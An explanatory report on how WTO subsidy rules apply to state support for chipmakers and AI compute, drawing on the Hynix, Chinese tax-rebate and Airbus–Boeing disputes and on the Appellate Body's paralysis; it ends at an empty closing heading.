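# WTO subsidy rules and state support for semiconductors and AI compute

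## What the WTO subsidy rules say and how they are enforced

The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers the trade agreements that most of the world's governments have signed, and it runs a system for settling disputes over them. Its main rules on subsidies are in the *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures*, or SCM Agreement, which came into force in 1995. The agreement covers support for producers of goods such as steel, aircraft and memory chips. Governments now give grants, tax credits, cheap loans and cheap electricity to chipmakers and to builders of AI compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power that companies use to train and run AI models. *Running up that hill* (Fetzer, Martinez and Tao, 2026) counted the goals in the industrial-policy documents of China and the G7 countries and found that frontier technology, AI and quantum came up more often than any other.

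Economists usually justify subsidy rules by the harm that one country's subsidies do to others. Grossman and Sykes (2025), in *International Discipline of Government Subsidies*, describe two firms from different countries that compete for sales in a third. Each government gains by subsidising its own firm, because the rival then cuts its output and loses market share. So both governments may subsidise, even if both would be better off if neither did. On this account, the rules exist to deal with such spillovers, not to stop governments from wasting their own taxpayers' money. The SCM Agreement broadly fits this account. It bans two narrow kinds of subsidy outright and allows the rest unless they damage another member's trade interests. Members cannot bring complaints under it about other kinds of damage, such as harm to the climate or public safety.

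### What counts as a subsidy

To illustrate the test, suppose a country called Norland wants a memory-chip plant that costs $10 billion to build. Its government offers a chipmaker a $1 billion grant, a $1 billion tax credit, a $3 billion loan from a state bank at 2 per cent interest, and electricity from the state utility at 4 cents a kilowatt-hour. A government fund buys $500 million of the company's shares, and the transport ministry widens the motorway past the site.

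Article 1 first requires a financial contribution by a government or public body. The grant, the loan and the share purchase are direct transfers of funds. The tax credit is revenue that the government would otherwise have collected, and the electricity is a good or service that the government provides. The motorway does not count, because Article 1 exempts general infrastructure. A substation that served only the chip plant probably would not be exempt. Gourgourinis (2023) explains in *Domestic Investment Incentives in International Trade Law* that infrastructure is general only if it is not too particular to one beneficiary. He also notes that the list of financial contributions is exhaustive, so some regulatory favours to investors escape the agreement however valuable they are. Governments have often fought over whether a state bank's loan counts. It does if the bank is a public body,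 an entity that the law treats as part of government. A private bank's loan would also count if the government had directed the bank to make it.

The contribution must also confer a benefit, which means that it must leave the company better off than it would be on market terms. Article 14 supplies the yardsticks, formally for countervailing duty investigations:

- A grant is all benefit, since no market hands out free money, and the same goes for the tax credit.
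- For a loan, the benefit is the gap between what the company pays and what it would pay on a comparable commercial loan that it could actually get. If commercial lenders would charge Norland's chipmaker 6 per cent, the state loan saves it $120 million in the first year.
- Electricity confers a benefit if the price is less than adequate by the standard of market conditions in the country itself. At a market price of 7 cents, a plant that uses a billion kilowatt-hours a year saves $30 million.
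- Shares confer a benefit only if the purchase departs from the usual practice of private investors. If private funds bought in at the same price and on the same terms, Norland's $500 million is probably no subsidy at all.

All of this depends on a market price for comparison. Where the state sets or heavily influences interest rates, power prices and investment, the comparison becomes doubtful. Grossman and Sykes ask whether the rules can work for China at all or whether it needs a separate regime.

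Article 2 adds that the rules apply only to specific subsidies, meaning those that go to particular firms, industries or regions. Norland's tax credit names semiconductor makers, so it is specific on its face. A credit open to every manufacturer, on objective criteria and with automatic eligibility, would normally fall outside the rules, and so would a cut in the general rate of company tax. A subsidy can still be specific in practice if the law is worded neutrally. A panel or investigator may look at who received the money, whether a few firms used most of it or got disproportionately large amounts, and how officials used their discretion. Specificity is hardest to establish for Norland's electricity. If every factory in the country pays 4 cents, a complainant would have to show that a limited group of users takes most of the cheap power.

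### Prohibited and actionable subsidies

Once a measure passes these tests, its legal treatment depends on the conditions attached to it. Article 3 bans two kinds of subsidy without requiring proof of harm: those conditional on exporting, and those conditional on using domestic instead of imported goods (a local-content condition). If Norland's grant contract required the company to buy half its machines from Norland's toolmakers, or to sell half its chips abroad, the grant would be a prohibited subsidy. The ban also covers subsidies that are tied to exports in fact, even without such a clause, but showing that the recipient exports is not enough to prove the tie.

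Norland may, however, require the company to build the plant in Norland. That condition restricts where the company produces, but the company can still buy its inputs anywhere. Gourgourinis draws this distinction from a dispute over US tax incentives, in which the WTO's appeal judges held that a subsidy is not prohibited just because it increases the supply of domestic goods and so hurts imports. This reading gives governments generous room for industrial policy, since they can openly pay a chipmaker to move production onto their territory without violating Article 3.

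Without the forbidden conditions, Norland's package is an actionable subsidy. It is lawful until another member proves that it causes adverse effects under Article 5. These are injury to that member's domestic industry, loss of benefits the member negotiated under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), and serious prejudice to its interests. Subsidy complaints depend mostly on serious prejudice. Under Article 6, it can arise when a subsidy displaces a competitor's goods in the subsidising country or in a third country, or when it causes significant price undercutting, depressed prices or lost sales. This is hard to prove, as the long disputes over Airbus and Boeing aircraft showed.

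So the legality of Norland's plant depends partly on who else makes memory chips. Suppose a chipmaker in neighbouring Southmark loses a large contract in a third country to Norland's cheaper product. Southmark then has some grounds for a case. A country that only buys memory chips has none, since it gets them for less. A case is also harder to make while the plant is being built, which takes years, because it isn't selling anything yet. A threat of serious prejudice is enough in principle, but the complaining country has to argue about future sales in a market whose prices may have changed completely by the time production starts.

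Complainants once had an easier path. Under Article 6.1, a subsidy worth more than 5 per cent of a product's value raised a presumption of serious prejudice, which the subsidising government then had to rebut. The same agreement sheltered some subsidies from challenge. Article 8 protected, on conditions:

- aid for up to 75 per cent of the cost of industrial research, or 50 per cent of the cost of development work short of a commercial product;
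- aid to disadvantaged regions, which a government had to identify by measures such as low income or high unemployment;
- one-off aid for up to 20 per cent of the cost of adapting existing plants to new environmental rules.

Under Article 31, the presumption of harm and the protection for research subsidies applied for five years. Members did not renew them, and both lapsed at the end of 1999. Since then, government funding for chip research has had no special protection, and a member that objects to it has had to prove harm without the presumption. Members must still notify the WTO of their specific subsidies by 30 June each year, in enough detail for others to judge the effects on trade.

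### Complaints and countervailing duties

Southmark can bring a complaint at the WTO, which only governments may do, or impose a countervailing duty, an extra tariff that offsets the subsidy on goods entering its own market. Grossman and Sykes expect a country to prefer the duty when it worries mainly about imports at home, and a complaint when its firms are losing sales abroad. The duty does not help a Southmark chipmaker whose customers are all in third countries.

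| | Complaint against a prohibited subsidy (Article 4) | Complaint against an actionable subsidy (Article 7) | Countervailing duty (Articles 10 to 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | WTO panel | WTO panel | Authorities of the importing country |
| What needs proof | A subsidy with an export or local-content condition | A specific subsidy that harms the complainant's trade interests | A specific subsidy, injury to domestic producers, and a causal link |
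| Official time limit | Panel report within 90 days | Panel report within 120 days | Investigation within a year, or 18 months at most |
| Remedy | Withdrawal of the subsidy without delay | Removal of the harm or withdrawal of the subsidy, within six months | Extra tariff no higher than the subsidy |
| If the subsidy continues | "Appropriate" countermeasures | Countermeasures in proportion to the harm | The duty stays, but lapses after five years unless a review supports it |

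A countervailing duty case normally starts when companies that compete with the imports apply to their own government. The firms backing the application must produce at least a quarter of domestic output and more than half of the output of all firms that support or oppose it. The authorities must then show that subsidised imports are injuring the industry, and they may not count damage from other causes, such as a slump in demand. They must drop the case if the subsidy is worth less than 1 per cent of the product's value. They can impose a provisional duty 60 days after the investigation opens, which is far quicker than any WTO ruling.

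The duty may not exceed the subsidy. If Southmark's investigators spread Norland's grant and tax credit over ten years, those two items come to $200 million a year. The loan adds $120 million and the electricity $30 million, for a total of $350 million. That is 7 per cent of annual sales of $5 billion, so Southmark may add at most 7 per cent to the tariff. It may pursue a duty and a complaint in parallel, but it may apply only one form of relief for the effects in its own market.

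A complaint begins with consultations between the two governments. If these fail, the complainant can ask the Dispute Settlement Body, a meeting of all WTO members, to set up a panel, which hears the case and writes a report. The report binds the parties once the Dispute Settlement Body adopts it. Adoption is almost automatic, because only a consensus against the report can stop it and the winner would have to join that consensus. The loser can appeal before the report is adopted. Until 2019, appeals went to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal whose reports the members adopted in the same near-automatic way.

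If the losing country ignores the ruling, the complainant can ask for permission to retaliate, typically by raising tariffs on that country's goods. An arbitrator can check the amount of retaliation. The WTO collects no fines and cannot cancel a subsidy. Grossman and Sykes describe the system as self-help under central supervision, which implies that a ruling is more useful to a country with a large market it can restrict access to.

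### Dispute settlement since 2019

The Appellate Body has seven seats, and three members hear each case. Members' terms began to run out in 2017, and only one member remained by December 2019, according to *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, a note from Japan's economy and trade ministry (METI). That was too few to hear an appeal, and the last member's term ended a year later. The seats are empty because WTO members fill them by consensus and the United States has refused to agree.

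In September 2026 the United States blocked the start of a selection process for Appellate Body members for the hundredth time, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. The count had reached 102 by 24 November, according to the WTO's summary of that day's meeting, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Colombia made the proposal to start the process on behalf of 132 members. The United States answered that the Appellate Body had created rights and obligations that members never agreed to, and cited 56 examples between 2000 and 2019. It also rejected the argument that the body should resume work while members discuss reform.

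Under the SCM Agreement, the Dispute Settlement Body adopts a panel report unless a party gives notice of appeal. Because the appeals tribunal has no members, the losing party can stop the case by appealing, even without a good legal argument. Trade lawyers call this an appeal into the void. The complainant then never reaches the stage at which it could ask to retaliate. The WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) counted 25 disputes with appeals pending at the end of 2022. The United States has since appealed a ruling on its Inflation Reduction Act tax credits, as RFD News' *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement* mentions.

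In April 2020 a group of members that included the EU and China set up a substitute for the defunct Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Participants promise not to block rulings in disputes with one another by appealing to the Appellate Body. Pauwelyn (2023) explains the procedure in *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)*. When a panel begins, the two governments sign an arbitration agreement for that case. A party that disagrees with the panel's findings can have the proceedings suspended just before the report goes out to all members, and then appeal to three arbitrators drawn at random from a pool of ten, who have 90 days to rule. Their award binds the parties without any vote, and the ordinary rules on compliance and retaliation apply to it.

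The first award came in December 2022, in an EU complaint about Colombian duties on frozen fries. It took 74 days, compared with an average of 360 for the Appellate Body's last twenty appeals. Pauwelyn concedes that the arrangement is only a political commitment to sign an agreement in each future case, but participants had signed one in all eight disputes that had reached a panel by then. That is decent evidence that participants keep the commitment in ordinary trade disputes, though a dispute over a national chip programme would be a harder test.

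Cambodia's entry in September 2026 brought the arrangement to 62 WTO members with 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). The 62 include the EU and each of its 27 member states. The list in Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026), to which only Cambodia has since been added, includes China, Japan and the EU but not the United States, South Korea or Taiwan (a WTO member under the name Chinese Taipei). A dispute between the EU and China over chip subsidies could therefore end in a binding ruling. In a dispute between China and the United States, or between the EU and South Korea, the losing side could block a binding ruling by appealing, unless the two had agreed otherwise beforehand.

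An importing country can impose countervailing duties on its own authority, without going through WTO dispute settlement. The paralysis of the Appellate Body even makes these duties harder to overturn. If Norland persuaded a panel that Southmark's 7 per cent duty was unlawful, and the two had no arbitration agreement, Southmark could file an appeal that no one can hear and keep collecting the duty. Norland's exporters could still challenge it in Southmark's own courts, since Article 23 requires independent review of such duties.

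Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to stay out of action for years. As of its October update, Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), which follows the reform talks, had found no reported progress on dispute settlement since December 2024. Later that month, members held an information session on, among other things, making panel reports final. That would end appeals into the void by removing the right to appeal, which the interim arrangement exists to preserve.

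Governments filed more WTO complaints in 2025 than in any year since 2019, according to the trade-law site WorldTradeLaw.net in *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026). Few of the large chip programmes have been challenged, however, and the lack of a working Appellate Body may not be the main reason. Fetzer and colleagues argue that action against today's strategic subsidies is technically possible under the SCM Agreement but diplomatically impossible, because every major economy grants such subsidies and would invite a case against itself. "Impossible" is too strong, since the US tax credits did go before a panel. But governments would still have this reason not to sue if the Appellate Body returned, and a government that was challenged could still try to defend its chip subsidies on national security grounds.

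## The chip disputes of the 2000s: Hynix and China's tax rebate

Governments brought four disputes over chips to the WTO in the 2000s, when the Appellate Body still had judges. Three concerned Hynix, a South Korean maker of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers. The company, now SK Hynix, has since become a leading supplier of memory for AI chips, but at the end of 2000 it could not repay its maturing bonds.

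Its creditors rescued it in four steps, which the Appellate Body set out in its report on the American duty, the WTO's *United States* (2005):

- In December 2000 a group of banks lent Hynix 800 billion won to cover debt due in early 2001.
- The state-run Korea Development Bank bought 80 per cent of its maturing bonds. Hynix replaced these with new bonds, most of which went to investors in bundles with a partial guarantee.
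- In May 2001 a council of 17 creditors gave the company more time to repay and refinanced part of its debt.
- In October 2001 creditors swapped almost 3 trillion won of debt for shares, wrote off 1.45 trillion won and made new loans.

Micron, an American competitor, asked for a countervailing duty in November 2002. The US Commerce Department put Hynix's subsidies at 44.29 per cent of the value of its chips, and the United States charged a duty at that rate from August 2003. Samsung's rate was 0.04 per cent, too low for a duty. The EU also imposed a duty on Hynix in August 2003, at 34.8 per cent, and Japan imposed one of 27.2 per cent in January 2006. Micron's European arm and Germany's Infineon made up the industry that the EU was protecting. Micron's Japanese arm applied for Japan's duty together with Elpida, according to the Appellate Body's report on that case, the WTO's *Japan* (2007).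 Korea challenged all three duties at the WTO.

### When a private bank's loan counts as state support

The Korea Development Bank was a public body, so its money counted as a government contribution. The status of the commercial banks was less clear. The Korean government owned or controlled some, such as Korea Exchange Bank, but the Commerce Department did not class these as public bodies. The government had a small stake or none in others, such as Hana Bank and Kookmin Bank. Under Article 1 of the SCM Agreement, money from a private body counts only if the government "entrusts or directs" that body to provide it. Without this clause, a government could avoid the rules by having private banks provide the money.

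The Commerce Department had no written order to the banks, so it argued from circumstantial evidence that the government had a policy of saving Hynix, had influence over the creditors and had used that influence. Regulators had relaxed the limit on lending to a single borrower so that banks could lend Hynix more. An official had attended a creditors' meeting to urge the banks to carry out their agreement. Regulators had also threatened to fine Hana Bank if it did not help another company in the Hyundai group, to which Hynix had belonged. Kookmin Bank had warned American investors in a 2001 prospectus that government policy might lead it to make loans it would otherwise refuse.

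Some of the evidence, however, suggested that the banks had commercial reasons to support Hynix. Kookmin's internal papers gave nine reasons for joining the December 2000 loan, and the United States did not dispute that eight of them were commercial. Four banks that refused to join the October 2001 rescue instead took interest-free five-year debentures, which covered their secured loans in full but only 25.46 per cent of their unsecured ones. A bank facing such a loss might well have chosen to keep supporting Hynix without pressure from officials.

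In February 2005 the panel sided with Korea. It looked for acts of delegation or command, and it often asked whether a single piece of evidence was enough to show that the government had directed the banks. The Appellate Body reversed the panel's decision in June. It held that a government entrusts a bank when it gives the bank responsibility for a task, and directs a bank when it exercises authority over it. In most cases this will involve some threat or inducement. Policy statements, encouragement and the side effects of ordinary regulation are not enough. If the bank refuses to provide the money, there is no financial contribution. Investigators may rely on circumstantial evidence. A panel must then consider whether the evidence as a whole reasonably supports their conclusion, and may not decide the question afresh.

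The Appellate Body did not decide whether the evidence against Korea was sufficient, so the case settled the legal test but not whether Korea had directed the banks. It also left much to the judgement of the importing country's investigators, who here were acting on a petition from Hynix's main American rival.

The United States did lose on its finding of injury. The panel had also faulted that finding, and the United States did not appeal that part, as Prusa notes in *US*, a commentary on the case. The duty stayed in force while the United States dealt with the ruling, according to InternetNews' *U.S. Wins Appeal Against Korean Chip Maker*.

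### What the rescue was worth

Even if a government has directed the banks, investigators have to measure the benefit. They apply the same private-investor test to a swap of debt for shares as to a share purchase, and judge the investment by how it looked at the time. Hynix's later success therefore does not prove that the October 2001 swap was sound.

The test is awkward to apply to existing creditors. Suppose a bank is owed $100 million by a failing chipmaker and would get back $25 million if the company closed. Swapping the debt for shares probably worth $40 million makes sense for the bank, though no outsider would pay $100 million for them. Korea's banks might have been in this position. But the US Commerce Department refused to use their behaviour as a market benchmark, because it had already found that the government was directing them. The department therefore used the same finding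 both to treat the banks' money as a government contribution and to exclude the most obvious evidence that the terms were commercial.

An invented case shows how investigators calculate a subsidy rate for a rescued company. On government instructions, banks swap $500 million of a chipmaker's debt for shares that private investors would value at $200 million. They also lend it $400 million at 5 per cent interest, when a commercial lender would have charged 15 per cent. The company sells $1 billion of chips a year. The importing country spreads one-off benefits over five years without adding interest.

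| | Measured against market terms | Treated as a grant |
|---|---|---|
| Debt-for-share swap | $300 million, or $60 million a year | $500 million, or $100 million a year |
| New loan | $40 million a year in saved interest | $400 million, or $80 million a year |
| Total per year | $100 million | $180 million |
| Highest lawful or claimed duty | 10 per cent | 18 per cent |

If the investigators can prove direction only for banks that supplied half of each item, the market-based rate drops to 5 per cent.

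The EU had calculated its duty as if every subsidy it found in the Hynix rescue were a grant. The panel in DS299, Korea's case against the duty, rejected this method, according to conclusions the WTO published in June 2005. A company has to repay a loan, and in a debt-for-equity swap its owners give up part of the business, so neither is worth as much as a grant of the same size. The panel also found that the EU had not properly shown a government contribution in the May 2001 restructuring or a benefit from the December 2000 loan. Neither side appealed. The EU kept the duty but recalculated it at a slightly lower rate.

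Japan's duty failed partly because of its timing. Japan had spread the benefit of the October 2001 rescue over five years, ending in 2005, but began charging the duty in 2006. In DS336 the Appellate Body ruled that Japan could not levy a duty for a subsidy whose benefit had already ended by Japan's own calculation. *Japan*, Crowley and Palmeter's legal and economic analysis of the ruling, treats the proper length of a duty on a one-off subsidy as one of the main problems in the case. Japan cut the rate in 2008, and Korea disputed whether that was enough. A compliance panel expected to finish in June 2009, according to the US Trade Representative's *Countervailing Duties on Dynamic Random Access Memories from Korea*, but Japan ended the duty that April.

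Economists sometimes compare state shareholdings across countries by measuring the benefit after the investment is made. In a 2019 study of chip subsidies, the OECD compared the returns of companies with government investors with the returns that private investors would reasonably expect. If investors would want 12 per cent a year on a $500 million stake and it earns 5 per cent, the gap is $35 million a year. Wolff (2022), in *International Cooperation in the Semiconductor Sector*, quotes the OECD's statement that below-market equity is among the hardest kinds of support to identify and quantify. The method also counts bad luck as a subsidy, since a sound investment can still lose money. Any case over the US government's stake in Intel or China's chip funds would face the same difficulty.

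### China's tax rebate

The fourth dispute, DS309, ended without a ruling. China charged value-added tax of 17 per cent on chips but refunded most of it to companies that made them in China, leaving them an effective rate of about 3 per cent. China also gave refunds that favoured chips designed in the country. US chip exports to China were $2.02 billion in 2003, according to USTR, so the full tax on them would have been about $343 million.

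The United States filed its complaint in March 2004. It relied mainly on the GATT's national treatment rule, which forbids governments from taxing imports more heavily than similar domestic goods. A violation of this rule is much easier to prove than serious prejudice, because the complainant only has to compare tax rates and does not need to show lost sales.

The two governments signed a settlement in Geneva that July. It ended the first complaint China had faced as a WTO member (Dai, 2004, *Agreement ends first complaint at WTO*, China Daily). China agreed to immediately stop certifying new products and companies for refunds, and to end the refunds on Chinese-made chips by April 2005 (*U.S., China Settle Dispute over Semiconductor Tax Refunds*, 2004). In October 2005 both governments told the WTO that China had carried out the terms.

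The settlement did not stop China from supporting its chipmakers in other ways. The national treatment rule exempts subsidies that a government pays only to domestic producers. China could have given its chipmakers the same money as grants, and the United States would then have had to prove harm under the SCM Agreement.

### Has anyone challenged a chip subsidy?

The United States took China's rebate, a tax break for domestic chipmakers, to the WTO. The Hynix cases also led WTO judges to examine in detail whether a chipmaker had received subsidies. In the abstract of *Semiconductor subsidies and WTO rules* (2024), the trade economist Gary Hufbauer writes that chip subsidies "have never been challenged in the GATT or WTO", and only rarely in dealings between individual governments. Taken literally, the claim about the GATT and WTO is too strong.

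But Hufbauer is right about the kind of case that matters most for today's programmes, because no complainant in the four cases asked a panel to rule that a government's support for its chipmakers had caused serious prejudice and must end. In the Hynix disputes, Korea challenged the importing countries' duties, so a ruling could at most have required those countries to change or drop them. Even if Korea had lost on every point, it could have gone on supporting Hynix. In DS309, the United States challenged unequal taxation. Kim (2025), a law review article on the US CHIPS Act, still discusses a WTO case against such subsidies as a possibility.

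Hufbauer thinks the reasons for this restraint will last, and expects a permanent lack of subsidy discipline for chips and similar industries. One likely reason is the fear of countersuits that Fetzer and colleagues describe. Wolff, a lawyer for the US chip industry before he became a deputy head of the WTO, puts more weight on weaknesses in the remedies, which usually arrive after much of the harm is done. A company that loses sales in a third country also cannot count on that country to impose a duty, because buyers there are getting cheaper chips. Governments also report their subsidies late, incompletely or not at all.

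These reasons fit the record fairly well. Hynix sold finished memory chips in its competitors' markets, so they could ask their own governments for a duty. Competitors don't have that option when a subsidized plant will mainly serve customers elsewhere. "Permanent" is still a bold prediction, because a slump in chip prices could make some governments much more willing to sue.

### The chip producers' own guidelines

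The main chip-producing governments have a separate forum for these questions, the Governments/Authorities Meeting on Semiconductors (GAMS). It grew out of a 1996 arrangement between the United States and Japan and now also includes the EU, South Korea, Taiwan and China. The industry associations of the same six meet as the World Semiconductor Council. In its *21st WSC Joint Statement* (2017), the council asked the governments to adopt guidelines on "regional support", the forum's term for subsidies, and they did so later that year.

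On paper, the guidelines go further than the SCM Agreement. They cover services as well as goods, and they apply to share purchases by any entity over which a government has "substantial influence". A member should not give a subsidy that causes or threatens harm to another member's chip industry, including one with a substantial risk of creating capacity that is "not commercially justified". That wording would let a member object while a plant is still under construction. In January 2020 the United States, the EU and Japan proposed adding a similar test of distorted capacity to the WTO rules, but Wolff notes that they never finalised the plan.

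The guidelines also list acceptable support, such as training programmes, grants for basic research, and measures that raise demand for chips without discriminating against foreign ones. AI is among the examples of demand that governments may support. In effect, the list brings back, for semiconductors, a protected category like the one that lapsed from the SCM Agreement.

The guidelines are not enforceable, however, as there is no tribunal and they set no penalty for members that ignore them. Wolff points out that the ban on harmful subsidies uses "should not" where a binding text would have "shall not". Members are only "expected" to answer written questions about a programme whose details they have not published. The one firm requirement is that a member "shall consult" when another member asks.

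The exchange of information has had some success. By 2026 the governments and the industry had reviewed 42 support programmes and discussed 12 more at workshops in Berlin in 2024 and Busan in 2025, according to a joint statement from the World Semiconductor Council (2026). That June, however, the council noted that the governments disagreed about what counts as regional support and had not indicated any plan to hold a workshop at their October meeting in Sapporo. It asked them whether they meant to finish reviewing the 12 programmes, begin another round, or continue only informally.

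## Airbus and Boeing: what it takes to prove harm from a subsidy

No chip dispute has depended on proving serious prejudice, so the best guide to proving it is the pair of disputes over Airbus and Boeing, which the United States and the EU fought from 2004 to 2021. Large aircraft and advanced chips have similar economics. A new aircraft or chip plant costs billions of dollars before it earns anything, and unit costs fall as the manufacturer gains experience. Few companies can stay in such a business, and governments want to keep their own manufacturers partly for military reasons.

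### The two complaints

The United States filed its complaint (DS316) about European support for Airbus on 6 October 2004. It claimed that Airbus had received more than 300 separate subsidies over almost forty years (quoted in Lester 2011, *The WTO EC*). The most important were launch loans from France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom, which helped Airbus develop each new model. Airbus repaid them through a levy on the aircraft it delivered.

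Suppose a government lends $1 billion and collects $4 million on each of the first 400 aircraft sold. It gets back $1.6 billion if all 400 sell, but if only 100 sell, it gets $400 million and has no claim to the rest. A commercial lender would want a high return for that risk, and the European governments accepted a lower one. The two sides' experts disagreed about how much a lender would want, but the loans were below the market rate even on the EU expert's figures. The Appellate Body upheld the finding of a benefit on that basis in 2011.

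The United States also argued that some of the loans for the A380 were export subsidies, which would have spared it from having to prove harm. The panel agreed, but the Appellate Body reversed the finding. It held that the loans had to give Airbus an incentive to export a larger share of its A380s than it otherwise would have, and that the governments' expectation that most would be exported was not enough. Under this test, a grant to a chipmaker that would sell 80 per cent of its output abroad with or without the money would not be an export subsidy.

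The EU countersued on the same day in 2004 and filed a fuller complaint, DS353, on 27 June 2005. It covered ten categories of support for Boeing, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *World Trade Organization announces decision in DS 353 dispute* (2012). These included tax breaks from Washington State, where Boeing builds most of its airliners, and research money from NASA and the Defense Department. The panel found subsidies of at least $5.3 billion between 1989 and 2006, about half from NASA.

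### Research contracts as subsidies

NASA paid Boeing to do aeronautical research and let it use government facilities and staff. The United States argued that NASA was buying research services. The SCM Agreement's list of financial contributions includes government purchases of goods but not of services, and the panel concluded that a true purchase of services falls outside the agreement. It did not think NASA's contracts qualified as purchases of services, because the work mainly served Boeing's own business.

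The Appellate Body reached the same result in 2012 for different reasons. It compared the contracts to a joint venture in which NASA supplied money and facilities while Boeing kept most of the commercially valuable results, including patent rights. A private company that paid for research would normally have kept more of the results, so Boeing received a benefit. The Appellate Body set aside the panel's view on purchases of services without deciding whether it was correct.

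This leaves governments some room to fund chip research through procurement. A defence ministry that pays a chipmaker to develop a manufacturing process and lets the company use the patents commercially runs much the same legal risk as NASA did. If the ministry buys a service for its own use at a market price, it has a good defence, though no appeal ruling confirms it.

### How the panels traced the harm

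Before a panel can find that one company took another's sales, it has to decide which products compete. The United States had treated all large Airbus aircraft as a single product, and the panel accepted this. The Appellate Body held that the panel should have examined the competition for itself, since an airline that needs a 150-seat aircraft will not buy an A380 instead. The definition can decide the outcome. ADS's *WTO reports on EU compliance in commercial aircraft dispute* explains that in 2018, when the Appellate Body ruled on European compliance, it upheld findings of lost sales only for twin-aisle and very large aircraft. That excluded single-aisle aircraft, which make up most of the industry's deliveries.

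Lost sales were relatively easy to identify because airlines place a few very large orders, usually after Airbus and Boeing compete for them, and the panel could examine each order. Emirates, Qantas and Singapore Airlines, for example, had ordered the A380. The panel also found that Airbus had displaced Boeing in several national markets. But the United States did not prove that the loans had depressed aircraft prices.

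The hardest part was showing that the subsidies had caused the losses. The Appellate Body requires a "genuine and substantial" link between the two. A subsidy need not be the only cause, but a panel must not attribute to it the effects of something else, such as a better product or a rival's mistakes. The panels tested this by asking what would have happened without the subsidy.

The panel concluded that Airbus could not have developed the aircraft it did, when it did, without launch loans. There might have been no Airbus, or a much weaker one with fewer models. Either way, Boeing would have won the disputed orders. The panel therefore did not need to work out how much the loans had lowered the price of each aircraft. Loans from the 1970s also mattered, because Airbus had used the experience from its early models to develop later ones. The reasoning is plausible, but it depends on how the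 industry would have developed over several decades without the loans, which nobody can check.

The argument about NASA was similar. The panel found that NASA's research had helped Boeing bring out the 787, a twin-aisle aircraft built largely from composite materials, earlier than it could have alone, and that Airbus had lost sales and had to accept lower prices for competing aircraft as a result. The Appellate Body upheld the main findings on the 787.

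Harm from Boeing's tax breaks was harder to prove, since they gave the company cash but no new technology. The panel inferred that Boeing had used them to cut prices. The Appellate Body thought the panel had not shown that the sums were large enough to change the outcome of most sales contests. It found lost sales in only two contests, both in 2005, where Boeing had been under heavy pressure to lower its price.

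The same problem would arise with Norland, the invented country with the subsidised memory-chip plant. Suppose its chipmaker wins an order by bidding $100 million against $104 million from Southmark's producer, and its subsidies are worth $7 million on that order. If the chipmaker used the whole subsidy to lower its price, it would have bid $107 million without the subsidy and lost to Southmark's producer. If it used only half, it would have bid $103.5 million and still won. Southmark therefore has to show that more than about 57 per cent of the subsidy went into lowering the price, and the best evidence of that is in the chipmaker's own files.

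### Fifteen years to retaliation

| | Against Airbus subsidies (DS316) | Against Boeing subsidies (DS353) |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | October 2004 | June 2005 |
| Panel report | June 2010 | March 2011 |
| Appellate Body report | May 2011 | March 2012 |
| Appellate Body report on compliance | May 2018 | March 2019 |
| Permission to retaliate | October 2019 | October 2020 |
| Yearly limit on retaliation | $7.5 billion | $4 billion |

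Much of the delay came from arguments about compliance. The EU said in December 2011 that it had complied, but the Appellate Body did not finally reject this claim until 2018. In *Measures Affecting Trade in Large Civil Aircraft* (2019), a WTO panel rejected a further EU claim of compliance. The EU appealed within days, just before the Appellate Body ceased to function, and the appeal has not been heard.

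Arbitrators set each side's limit on retaliation by estimating how much trade it had lost each year. In the Boeing case, the only subsidy the Appellate Body still found harmful in 2019 was a Washington State tax cut worth about $100 million a year to the company. The EU could therefore retaliate against roughly forty times as much trade as Boeing gained from the tax cut. A countervailing duty, by contrast, may not exceed the subsidy. This is the main attraction of a serious prejudice case for a government challenging chip subsidies, since a modest subsidy that decides who wins a few huge contracts can justify very large tariffs.

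The pressure had some effect. Washington State repealed its tax cut in the spring of 2020, and that July Airbus agreed to pay France and Spain higher interest on loans for the A350. But by then Airbus had finished developing the A350 and had decided to stop making the A380. The tariffs also fell on unrelated industries, such as cheese and tobacco. Businesses had paid over $3.3 billion in duties by June 2021, according to Rappler (2021).

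### The truce and the Airbus loan of 2026

The two sides suspended their tariffs for four months in March 2021 and then for five years from July. In the agreement USTR (2021) announced, they declared that any financing for large civil aircraft should be on market terms. Each side said it would fund research openly and not give its manufacturer support that harmed the other's. In HeraldNet's *EU, US reach deal to end Airbus-Boeing trade dispute*, the former US trade official William Reinsch says that the governments "kind of kicked the can down the road". The truce left open whether Airbus had to repay past subsidies.

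The truce has lasted beyond its original five years. The European Commission's *Reglamento de Ejecución (UE) 2026/1549 de la Comisión* (2026) extended the EU's suspension of tariffs from 11 July 2026 with no end date. The Commission reasoned that the United States had not brought back its own tariffs and that the facts of the disputes had changed little. It must keep the suspension under review and can take new action. The *Notice on the cooperative framework for Large Civil Aircraft* (2026) confirmed that month that Britain's separate truce with the United States continues.

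On 29 June the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, announced €3 billion ($3.4 billion) in loans to Airbus for research and development. Boeing asked the US government to seek a "full accounting" of the terms, according to The Standard's *Boeing asks US to intervene over record EU loan to Airbus*. On 26 October the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, complained that his office still had no details and warned that the loans might violate the truce. *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce* (Rogelberg, 2026) notes that the dispute could also endanger the wider US-EU trade deal.

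The EU replied that the loan was in line with the 2021 agreement and was not launch aid for a specific new aircraft, according to Naharnet's *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk* (2026). Neither side had reimposed tariffs by then. The launch aid argument is weaker than it looks, because the panel linked NASA's research money to the 787 even though that money was not tied to a specific aircraft either. The loan's interest rate matters more. If Airbus could borrow the €3 billion commercially at half a percentage point more, the benefit would be only €15 million a year. Without knowing the loan's terms, the United States cannot tell whether it includes any subsidy.

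### What would carry over to chips

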